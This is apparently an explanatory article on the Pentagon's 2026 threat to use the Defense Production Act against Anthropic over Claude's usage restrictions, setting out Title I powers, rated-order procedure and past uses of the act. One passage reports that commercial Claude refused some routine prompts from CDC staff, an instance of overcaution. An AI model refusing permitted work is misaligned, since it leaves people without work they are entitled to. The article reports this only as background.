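# The Defense Production Act Ultimatum in the Pentagon's Dispute with Anthropic

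## The dispute and the ultimatum of 24 February 2026

The Defense Production Act ("the act") is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence. Anthropic was then supplying its AI model, Claude, to the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead, and on Tuesday 24 February he gave the company until Friday to accept it. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would shut it out of defense work as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might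 sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the first threat. No sign has emerged that he carried out the second, so no court has ruled on whether such an order would be lawful.

The fullest account of how the two sides reached this point is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures against Anthropic were illegal. Her legal conclusions are not final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case on 25 September, and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. But this section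 concerns the background, and Lin's account of it rests mostly on facts that neither side disputed in her court.

### How the Pentagon came to use Claude

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on enormous datasets to learn patterns in language and produce humanlike responses. With the right tools, it can also act for its user, for instance by writing and running code, and complete long tasks with little supervision. US defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, describes these versions as better at handling classified information, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. They are also less likely than the civilian version to refuse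 work such as threat analysis.

The military mostly reached Claude through other companies' platforms. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) names two, Amazon's top-secret cloud and the AI platform of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Anthropic supplied the model, and needed a Top Secret facility clearance to do so for classified projects. A Pentagon security agency granted the clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two restrictions already in place.

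In July 2025 Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would help identify where the Pentagon could use Claude and eventually design a prototype service. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements, but Claude was the only model in use on classified systems when the ultimatum came, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. xAI had only recently signed a contract to bring in its own model, Grok.

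### Three layers of limits

People on both sides of the dispute spoke loosely of Claude's "safeguards" or "guardrails", terms that cover several different things. Whether the government could lawfully order the safeguards removed may depend on which of these it meant.

The deepest layer is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and one result is that the model declines some requests. Because this behavior is part of the model itself, nobody can patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before it goes into use. The District Court accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on a Pentagon system.

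The commercial product has real-time safeguards, separate software that checks for activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

The third layer is the usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was less restrictive than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called this a "purely contractual limit." Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the military does with the model.

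An episode from 2025 shows why the model's behavior and the contract terms should be considered separately. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts from agency staff. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to get it a suitable setup. The refusals were the problem, and nobody disputed the contract terms. In 2026 the Pentagon objected to the terms, while Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers for how Claude performed.

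### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept the "all lawful uses" clause. According to Anthropic, the talks then widened from GenAI.mil to every present and future deployment. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

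Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. Its objection to lethal autonomous warfare was about reliability, so it could lapse as the models improve. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude to select and attack targets without human oversight, and did not believe the model could do so safely. Chief executive Dario Amodei did not reject such weapons in principle. Amodei (2026) conceded in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

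Amodei's main objection to mass surveillance was that the law has fallen behind AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and until recently nobody could put them all together. A capable model can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do it for millions of people, a problem that a more accurate Claude would make worse. Anthropic also argued that AI makes mistakes here too and could sweep in more information about Americans than its user intended.

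So for Anthropic the word "lawful" was the problem. A clause limited to lawful uses protects people only as far as the law does.

### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's position was based on a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth told his senior leadership that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The order covered all suppliers, but the dispute arose with Anthropic. The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making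 an AI system behave as people intend.

Officials also made a more practical argument. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one told Albergotti, meaning that commanders cannot run an operation while checking it against a supplier's list of forbidden uses. On this view, the Pentagon, as the end user, is responsible for the legality of what it does, and a supplier has no standing to add conditions. The argument has some merit, since elected governments, rather than vendors, are supposed to decide how wars are fought, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

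The officials denied wanting to do the two things Anthropic had forbidden. Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who wrote on 26 February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's surveillance restriction placed no extra limit on the Pentagon, since the clause it wanted would exclude the same conduct. But Amodei said some mass surveillance is currently legal, and the clause would permit any that is. Parnell gave no details of what "all lawful purposes" would cover, so his assurance did not settle the point.

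Two incidents had made the argument personal. In one, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping to shoot down incoming missiles in a hypothetical attack. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defense. The accounts also differ on the details. Albergotti's sources spoke of hypersonic missiles and early December, while the defense official in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. Michael later swore in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to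 call them in real time for an exception. The contract drafts would show whether missile defense was allowed, but what Amodei said remains one side's word against the other's.

The other incident concerned the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military reportedly used Claude through Palantir. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that a Palantir executive interpreted the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising any concern.

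### The meeting

Hegseth brought much of his senior staff to the meeting on 24 February. Axios lists Michael, Parnell, Hegseth's deputy Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's top lawyer Earl Matthews, and the under secretary for acquisition. Amodei's group included Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who later described the meeting in a sworn statement. Her account is better evidence than that week's anonymous briefings because, although she worked for one of the parties, the government did not contest it and the District Court treated it as undisputed.

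By Heck's account, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He also said that his many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not call Claude unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. As the meeting ended, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

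The press accounts broadly agree with this. They put the deadline at 5:01 p.m., the time Parnell also gave in public. They conflict on the mood of the meeting. A senior defense official told Axios that it was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial and said nobody raised their voice. A person familiar with the meeting also called it "cordial" in the Associated Press report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech* (2026).

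A more important difference is whether Hegseth was threatening one measure or both. Heck described alternatives, and Axios reported an either/or. But a Pentagon official told Wang and Flaherty (2026), in *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology*, that Hegseth would both invoke the act and apply the supply chain label, and Albergotti heard the same. Amodei objected that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as indispensable to it. The threats make some sense as a choice between doing without Claude and taking it by force, but are much harder to explain together. By Thursday the act was no longer part of the Pentagon's public message, and Parnell's post that day mentioned only the end of the partnership and the supply chain label.

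Both sides had reason to think they had leverage. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defense official told Axios before the meeting. Axios also cited a source who rated Claude ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive cyber work. But other companies were coming around to the Pentagon's terms, which left Anthropic with limited bargaining power, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. With that option, the Pentagon had little obvious need for a law compelling Anthropic to keep supplying it, unless it badly wanted Claude in particular.

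### Two things the Pentagon might have demanded

On 26 February, two days after the meeting, *Military Times* carried an Associated Press explainer on what an order under the act might require of Anthropic. In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (the headline gets the act's name wrong), Grantham-Philips (2026) wrote that the government might force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without built-in safety limits, or to remove certain restrictions from its contract language.

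These orders would require very different work from Anthropic. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contract limits, no engineering would be needed. The same model would keep running on the same partner platforms, and only the list of permitted uses would change. If the Pentagon demanded a Claude without safety limits in the model itself, Anthropic would have to retrain it, building a model it did not yet have and had decided not to build.

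Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Grantham-Philips that either order would be unprecedented, since the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. He expected the government to lose in court. He and others also said that a company can resist an order under the act if it does not already make the product or if the terms are unreasonable. The first objection fits a demand for retraining better than a demand for new contract terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more guarded. He said that the government might try to overrule such objections and that litigation was a realistic prospect if neither side backed down.

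Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had made the same distinction a day earlier. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he judged the contract demand more likely and called forced retraining the more extreme possibility.

No written order under the act, or draft of one, is known to exist, so analysts must infer the demand from descriptions of the threat. Most of these describe something like the contract demand. Heck understood that the Pentagon would compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, meaning the two in the usage policy. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites sources who said officials had threatened to use the software "anyway", which suggests they meant the software as it stood. Amodei wrote of an order "to force the safeguards'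 removal", which could fit either demand, though the safeguards he had just described were the two exceptions in the contract.

The main evidence that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain its model comes from a senior defense official, who told Axios that the idea was to make the company adapt the model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Taken literally, that means retraining, but the official may have been using "model" and "safeguards" as loosely as most people did that week. Hegseth's January memorandum does not rule out retraining, because the paragraph that attacks usage policies also rejects models with ideological "tuning", which is done through training. But he objected to tuning on the grounds that it makes a model's answers less truthful. His remedy for limits on military use was contract language, which is also what he asked Amodei to accept on 24 February.

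The contract demand is therefore the better guess, though the Axios account is too direct to dismiss. The legal basis also has to be inferred. Rozenshtein concluded from the press reports that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the act's powers to compel.

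## What the Defense Production Act lets the President order

Three of the act's original seven titles remain in force. Under Title I, the President can make companies put defense orders ahead of other work and can direct where materials and services go. Title III uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand the supply of things the military needs, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title VII contains definitions and some general powers, including a power to demand information from companies. Most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

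Title II used to let the government requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and repealed the title in 2009. If the power had survived, the Pentagon might have tried to take a copy of Claude and run it without Anthropic's cooperation. Under the rest of the act, the Pentagon would have to order Anthropic to supply the model.

### The three powers in Title I

Title I's main powers come from section 101(a) of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), as amended (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)). This section lets the President set priorities, compel companies to accept orders, and make allocations.

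The priority power lets the President require that contracts or orders he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity and had orders from a bank and the Pentagon due on the same day, it would have to fill the Pentagon's first. Rozenshtein calls this queue-jumping and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. He considers the power well established and thinks the dispute with Anthropic was about something else, since the Pentagon was not complaining of slow service.

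Compelled acceptance goes further, because it can make a company take an order it would rather refuse. But Congress gave the President this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and "such priority" can only mean the priority in the first part of the statute's sentence. So compelled acceptance is a means of making the priority power work, since a company could otherwise avoid prioritizing the Pentagon's order by refusing it.

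Anthropic could argue that this power covers only whose orders are filled first. The company was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon and objected only to dropping the two restrictions. It had not turned the Pentagon away because other customers had used up its capacity. An order to accept the "all lawful uses" clause would instead settle what the Pentagon may do with the product.

The government can reasonably reply that an order a company refuses gets no priority, so forcing the company to accept it always assures priority in some sense, whatever the reason for the refusal. But this reading gives the words about purpose almost no effect, and courts usually try to give effect to every phrase in a statute. The narrower reading fits the sentence better, both when a company wants to fill its own orders first and in most other cases, but it would not help a company that simply refused to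 sell to the military.

The act is also unclear on whether a company must accept orders for products it does not ordinarily make. The President has to find only that the company is "capable" of performing the contract. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies take this to cover such products. Baker thinks Congress should have stated that clearly if it meant it. A separate wartime law in the U.S. Code is more explicit, obliging companies to fill orders for ships and war material of a kind they usually produce or are capable of producing.

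The allocation power has the broadest wording. The President may allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way, and "upon such conditions", as he thinks the national defense requires, and Congress did not tie this power to "assuring such priority". Allocating something means deciding who gets how much of it. During the Korean War, the government used the power to divide metals such as copper between military and civilian producers. The word "conditions" also helps the government, because Anthropic's two restrictions are themselves conditions on the use of a service. But the conditions must be attached to an allocation, and it is hard to see what the government would be allocating if it is not dividing up a limited supply.

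### Limits on what an order can require

The priority and acceptance powers do not cover "contracts of employment". The President can order Anthropic to perform a contract, but he cannot use these powers to make an engineer take or keep a job there. If enough staff resigned rather than carry out an order, the company might be unable to perform it. Congress did not repeat the exception in the allocation clause, which covers "services", but using that clause to conscript engineers would require a very strained reading of it.

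Section 104 sets two more limits. The government cannot use the act to impose wage or price controls without the approval of Congress. It also cannot use Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare unless the President, or a cabinet-level official he designates, authorizes it. Congress made no similar exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Government lawyers could therefore argue that Title I covers other kinds of weapons work, even when the supplier objects. That argument has some force, but it does not show that the government may rewrite the supplier's terms.

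### When the President must find a shortage

Before the President can use Title I in certain ways, Section 101(b) requires him to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the military cannot get what it needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

The government needs to make these findings only when it wants to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I at all, but its summary leaves out that limit. If every order required the findings, the Pentagon would have struggled to show that AI models were scarce, because it had agreements with three other AI developers. It might still have argued that models cleared for classified work were scarce.

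The history supports the narrower reading. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, Congress revised the subsection in 1953 to keep the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally end their use in the civilian market. The findings create an exception that allows the government to use the powers in that market. Commerce Department regulations contain the same limit.

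On 30 July 2026, Trump made both findings for certain recoverable critical minerals in *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) reports that a week later the Commerce Department barred companies from exporting specified materials without its permission. This is the kind of order the findings are meant for, because it controls what a whole class of sellers may do with their goods. An order telling Anthropic which civilian customers it could serve would probably need the findings too, but an order to supply the Pentagon would not, because Anthropic's other customers could keep buying Claude.

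### Whether the act covers AI

The Act's definitions don't mention AI, but they are broad enough to include it. "Materials" covers products and items of supply, and technical information and services that go with their use. "Services" covers any effort needed for the development, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or for "other national defense programs and activities". A critical technology can be any technology the President designates as essential to the national defense.

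The military mostly uses Claude through other companies' platforms, which makes it look more like a service than a product. Until Congress amended the act in 1991, that distinction would have mattered, because the general allocation power covered only materials and facilities. In 2009 Congress widened the definition of services, adding the phrase about other national defense programs. The definition of "facilities" includes buildings and services relating to their use, so it should cover data centers.

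The act's definition of "national defense" is slightly harder for the government to meet. Congress defined it as programs for military and energy "production or construction", homeland security, space and several other fields, plus "any directly related activity". An analyst who uses Claude to read intelligence reports is not producing or constructing anything, so the government would have to call this work a directly related activity, or homeland security if it concerns terrorism in the United States. A court would probably accept that, given how often the Pentagon already buys software under the priority power. Anthropic has better arguments about what the government may demand in an order than about whether the act applies to AI.

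### Who can give the order

These powers belong to the President, and Hegseth has only the share that presidents have delegated. Barack Obama divided them up in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*. The order assigned food to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, and civil transportation to Transportation. It assigned water to the Secretary of Defense and everything else, including AI services, to the Secretary of Commerce.

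The Pentagon can still place priority orders for AI. Obama's order directs the Commerce Department to let other agencies put priority ratings on their own contracts, as long as the contracts support an approved program. The Secretary of Defense approves the military programs, so the Pentagon could decide that a program using Claude is necessary for the national defense and then place a priority-rated order with Anthropic.

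By contrast, *Allocation Actions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a Commerce official to sign each allocation order. Commerce must first draw up a plan that covers the supply problem, the services it will allocate and the likely effect on the civilian market. The Pentagon would supply the written finding that its program serves the national defense, but it could not issue the order itself.

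Commerce has also accepted limits that are not in section 101(a). It may allocate only when priority orders cannot meet the defense need, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, a requirement that fits poorly with an order aimed at one company. A supplier cannot respond to an allocation order by raising its prices or changing its terms. This protects the government from worse terms, but it also makes the supplier's earlier terms the baseline.

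The President could reassign these powers. In March 2020 he gave the Secretary of Homeland Security Title I powers over health resources, which Obama's order had left with Health and Human Services, as the text in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders* shows. He could also give Hegseth Title I powers over AI. However, section 101(d) requires an agency head who receives these powers to issue formal rules for using them, so the Pentagon would need to write rules for AI. It would be quicker for the President to tell Commerce to act.

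### A rated order, step by step

Commerce's rules for priority orders are in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon wants Anthropic to provide enough Claude capacity for 5,000 intelligence analysts from 1 June, on the company's existing terms.

The Pentagon first confirms that the analysts' work belongs to an approved program. It then gives the order one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders over DO and unrated orders (SkyWater Technology, *Summary of DPAS Requirements*, 2025). The Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs, so this order would probably be DO.

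A rated order looks much like an ordinary contract or purchase order. It must include the rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that it is "a rated order certified for national defense use". Hegseth's spoken ultimatum on 24 February was therefore not a rated order, and it did not start the time limit for responding to one.

Once Anthropic receives the order, it has a fixed time to accept or reject it in writing. The limits were 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order until at least August 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) took effect. Both limits are much longer than the three days Hegseth gave Amodei. Orders for emergency preparedness can set shorter limits, but the analysts' order would not normally qualify.

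A company must generally accept every rated order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces the rule and its exceptions. If Anthropic cannot provide the capacity by 1 June, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must also reject a date that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted, unless the new order has a higher rating. It cannot refuse because it is busy with unrated commercial work.

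A company may also choose to reject a rated order, provided it does not discriminate among customers, if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the supplier does not supply the item or perform the service;
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, and is not the US government;
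- filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the act.

Anthropic would have little reason to use any of these against the hypothetical order, which is for an existing service on existing terms. The third might protect an unreleased model the company used only internally. The fourth could never apply to the Pentagon.

These grounds for rejecting a rated order all apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Pentagon can place the order, but it needs Commerce to remove those grounds. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could ask Commerce for special priorities assistance, which Commerce has discretion to give. eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* lists cases in which Commerce may decline, including when a buyer is trying to "overcome a supplier's regularly established terms of sale or conditions of doing business".

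Section 707 of the act bars a supplier from charging higher prices or imposing different terms for rated orders than for "generally comparable orders". Anthropic therefore could not invent a special restriction to punish the Pentagon for using the act, but the rule does not obviously forbid a restriction that also applies to comparable customers.

If Anthropic accepts a rated order from the Pentagon, its other customers will notice no change as long as it has enough capacity for everyone. Otherwise, it must delay unrated work until it can meet the Pentagon's delivery date, as FEMA's *Information for Contractors About Priority Rated Orders* explains. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government's Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021).

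If Anthropic also needs more computing power from a cloud provider to fill the order, eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* requires it to pass the rating on to that provider. The provider then has a rated order of its own and may have to delay work for its other customers.

eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* lets a company that objects to an order ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception, and appeal if Commerce says no. The usual grounds are that the order causes exceptional hardship or works against the purpose of the act. Asking for relief does not suspend the order, so Anthropic would have to keep serving the analysts unless Commerce agreed to a pause.

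### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Under 50 U.S.C. 4513, anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term is more worrying because the act defines "person" to include individuals as well as corporations, so prosecutors could in principle charge executives. A company can still reject a rated order on one of the permitted grounds without breaking the rules.

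Section 706 also lets the government ask a federal court to enforce the act, and the court must grant an order if the government shows that a company has violated the act or is about to. Such an order would probably put more pressure on Anthropic than the fine, since defying a court can bring further penalties for contempt. Because the government would have to make that showing first, Anthropic would have a chance to argue that the original demand was unlawful.

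Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission that results from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic delayed a hospital's work to make room for the Pentagon's analysts under such an order, the hospital could not win damages from Anthropic. The section does not compensate Anthropic for customers who leave.

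This makes it safer to obey first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein reports that Bullock expected Anthropic to respond to a formal order by complying under protest and immediately asking a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

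## How the act has been used before, including on AI companies

Dodge says that forcing Anthropic to supply a product it considers unsafe, or to change its terms of service, would be "without precedent" under the act. On the known record he is right, although a few past orders come closer to what the Pentagon threatened than that phrase suggests. Nobody can fully check the claim, because the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year and publishes few of them.

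### Priority orders in wars and disasters

Most uses of the act are routine priority ratings on military contracts. Companies seldom have a reason to resist the ratings, since they usually want the contracts. For decades hardly anyone outside the Defense Department used the law, according to American Affairs' *Economic Security Is National Security*.

The government has used the same power in civilian emergencies. Grantham-Philips reports that after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the government gave priority to contracts for food, bottled water, manufactured housing and repairs to the electrical system. The Congressional Research Service notes that it did the same for vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the infant formula shortage of 2022, the Biden administration told ingredient suppliers to serve formula makers before other customers. The formula makers welcomed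 the help, and no supplier is known to have refused.

These companies already sold the goods, and the government changed only who got them first. None of the companies had tried to limit what buyers could do with them, so the cases help little in judging an order against Anthropic.

### Companies that objected

The clearest case of the act being used on unwilling sellers is the California energy crisis of 2000–01. Wholesale prices had risen by as much as 800 percent, and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric was running out of money. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) reports that six natural gas suppliers threatened to stop deliveries. The Clinton administration then used the act to make 27 suppliers keep delivering, and George W. Bush briefly continued the policy.

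This precedent helps the Pentagon's case because it shows that the government can make a company keep serving a customer it would rather drop. But the suppliers had to deliver under the terms they had already agreed with the utility. If officials had followed that example with Anthropic, they would have ordered it to keep supplying Claude with the two restrictions in place.

In March 2020, Trump directed his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept and prioritize orders for ventilators. GM did not make ventilators, but it had already volunteered to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. The White House was unhappy about the price and the pace. GM took the contract and did not challenge the order.

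A week later Trump used the act on 3M, which makes respirator masks. Officials ordered masks for the United States and asked the company to stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected that health workers there depended on its masks and that cutting them off would have serious humanitarian consequences. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import more masks from its foreign factories and keep exporting. This is the known case most like Anthropic's, because a supplier objected on ethical grounds to part of what the government wanted. However, 3M was worried about who would go without masks, and did not object to the product or to how American hospitals would use it.

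In the 1960s the government also used the act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide for the Vietnam War that turned out to be dangerous. Veterans later blamed it for their illnesses and sued the chemical companies that made it. The companies settled, and two of them asked the government to repay their share of the settlement, arguing that it had compelled them to make the herbicide to its detailed specifications under threat of fines. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that the act can give a company a defense against lawsuits but does not require the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying.

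Agent Orange comes closest to contradicting Dodge, but does not quite do so. The companies that made it had not refused the orders on safety grounds, and they claimed that the government had known more about the hazards than they did. Anthropic, by contrast, says it understands its model's limits better than the Pentagon does.

### Allocation since the Korean War

The Korean War was the main test of the allocation power. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes an early explanation that the law would ensure manufacturers got the steel, aluminum and copper they needed for defense orders. Officials told companies how much metal they could have and what they could make with it. The rules covered whole industries and were meant to share out a shortage, though civilian manufacturers had reason to dislike them.

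The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1950 took a broad view of its powers. In a passage that Dodge and Tucker reproduce, it said that the government could bar the use of a material for a particular purpose, and could "divert that industry from one type of product or another". This passage is probably the best historical support for the Pentagon, because it shows that some of the act's drafters expected it to cover both how people used a product and what a factory made. But the committee wanted to limit use in order to save scarce materials, and the examples it stressed were metals, while the Pentagon wanted to remove limits on the use of Anthropic's AI, which was not running out.

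James Baker, the former military appeals judge, found that the government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks and other protective equipment, and the Commerce Department used it in August 2026 to impose the export controls on recoverable minerals described above. The mineral controls are mandatory for sellers, but they do not require sellers to produce anything or supply it to the government.

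An allocation order against Anthropic would revive a rarely used power and apply it to a single company that was already serving the Pentagon. A court could still uphold the order if the words of the act allow it, because the government does not lose a statutory power by not using it. But long disuse makes judges more suspicious when officials find a new purpose for an old law.

### The 2023 order on AI developers

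The government had already used the act on AI companies once. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the government's power under Title VII to collect information from companies. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model was known to have used at the time. They also had to report the results of their safety tests, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how they protected the weights from theft. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

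In January 2024, the Biden administration was starting to enforce a requirement that AI companies report their safety test results to the government, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

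A company could comply with Biden's order by sending documents. It remained free to choose which models to build, how to train them, whom to sell them to and on what terms. The order gave officials information about what a model could do, but no right to use it. An order to supply Claude would give the Pentagon use of the model, and an order to supply it without the two restrictions would also overrule Anthropic's decision about what the model was fit for. The government would need to rely on Title I for this, because the power to require information about a product does not imply the power to require a company to supply it.

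Even the reporting duty was controversial. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that the order would use powers meant for wartime to make the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, mainly on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

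The episode gives Anthropic a useful argument. The government's most aggressive earlier use of the act on AI developers only collected information from them, and Republicans still thought the order went too far. Thirteen months after President Trump revoked it, his administration threatened one of the same companies with something much more intrusive.

But the episode also weakens Anthropic's legal position. Biden's order treated the development of advanced AI as a matter of national defense under the act, and no developer is known to have challenged that in court. Government lawyers could say that presidents of both parties have taken the same view and that the industry went along with it. Pointing to Trump's revocation of the order would not refute this, because he dropped the policy without finding that the act had never allowed it. The government's argument would matter most if Anthropic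 claimed that the act does not apply to AI at all.

### Trump's second term: mostly money

Trump has invoked the act often since 2025, and headlines tend to describe every use the same way. Most of the measures offer companies money or legal help, which they can turn down.

In March 2025 Trump used Title III to encourage domestic mining. His *Memorandum on Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* then waived several conditions on Title III support for munitions, missiles, critical minerals, uranium, copper, potash and gold. The administration also used Title III to invest in MP Materials, a minerals company, without following the normal contracting laws, according to Dodge and Tucker. In April 2026 Trump issued a series of Title III determinations on energy, including natural gas pipelines and storage. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon's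 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for activities under the act.

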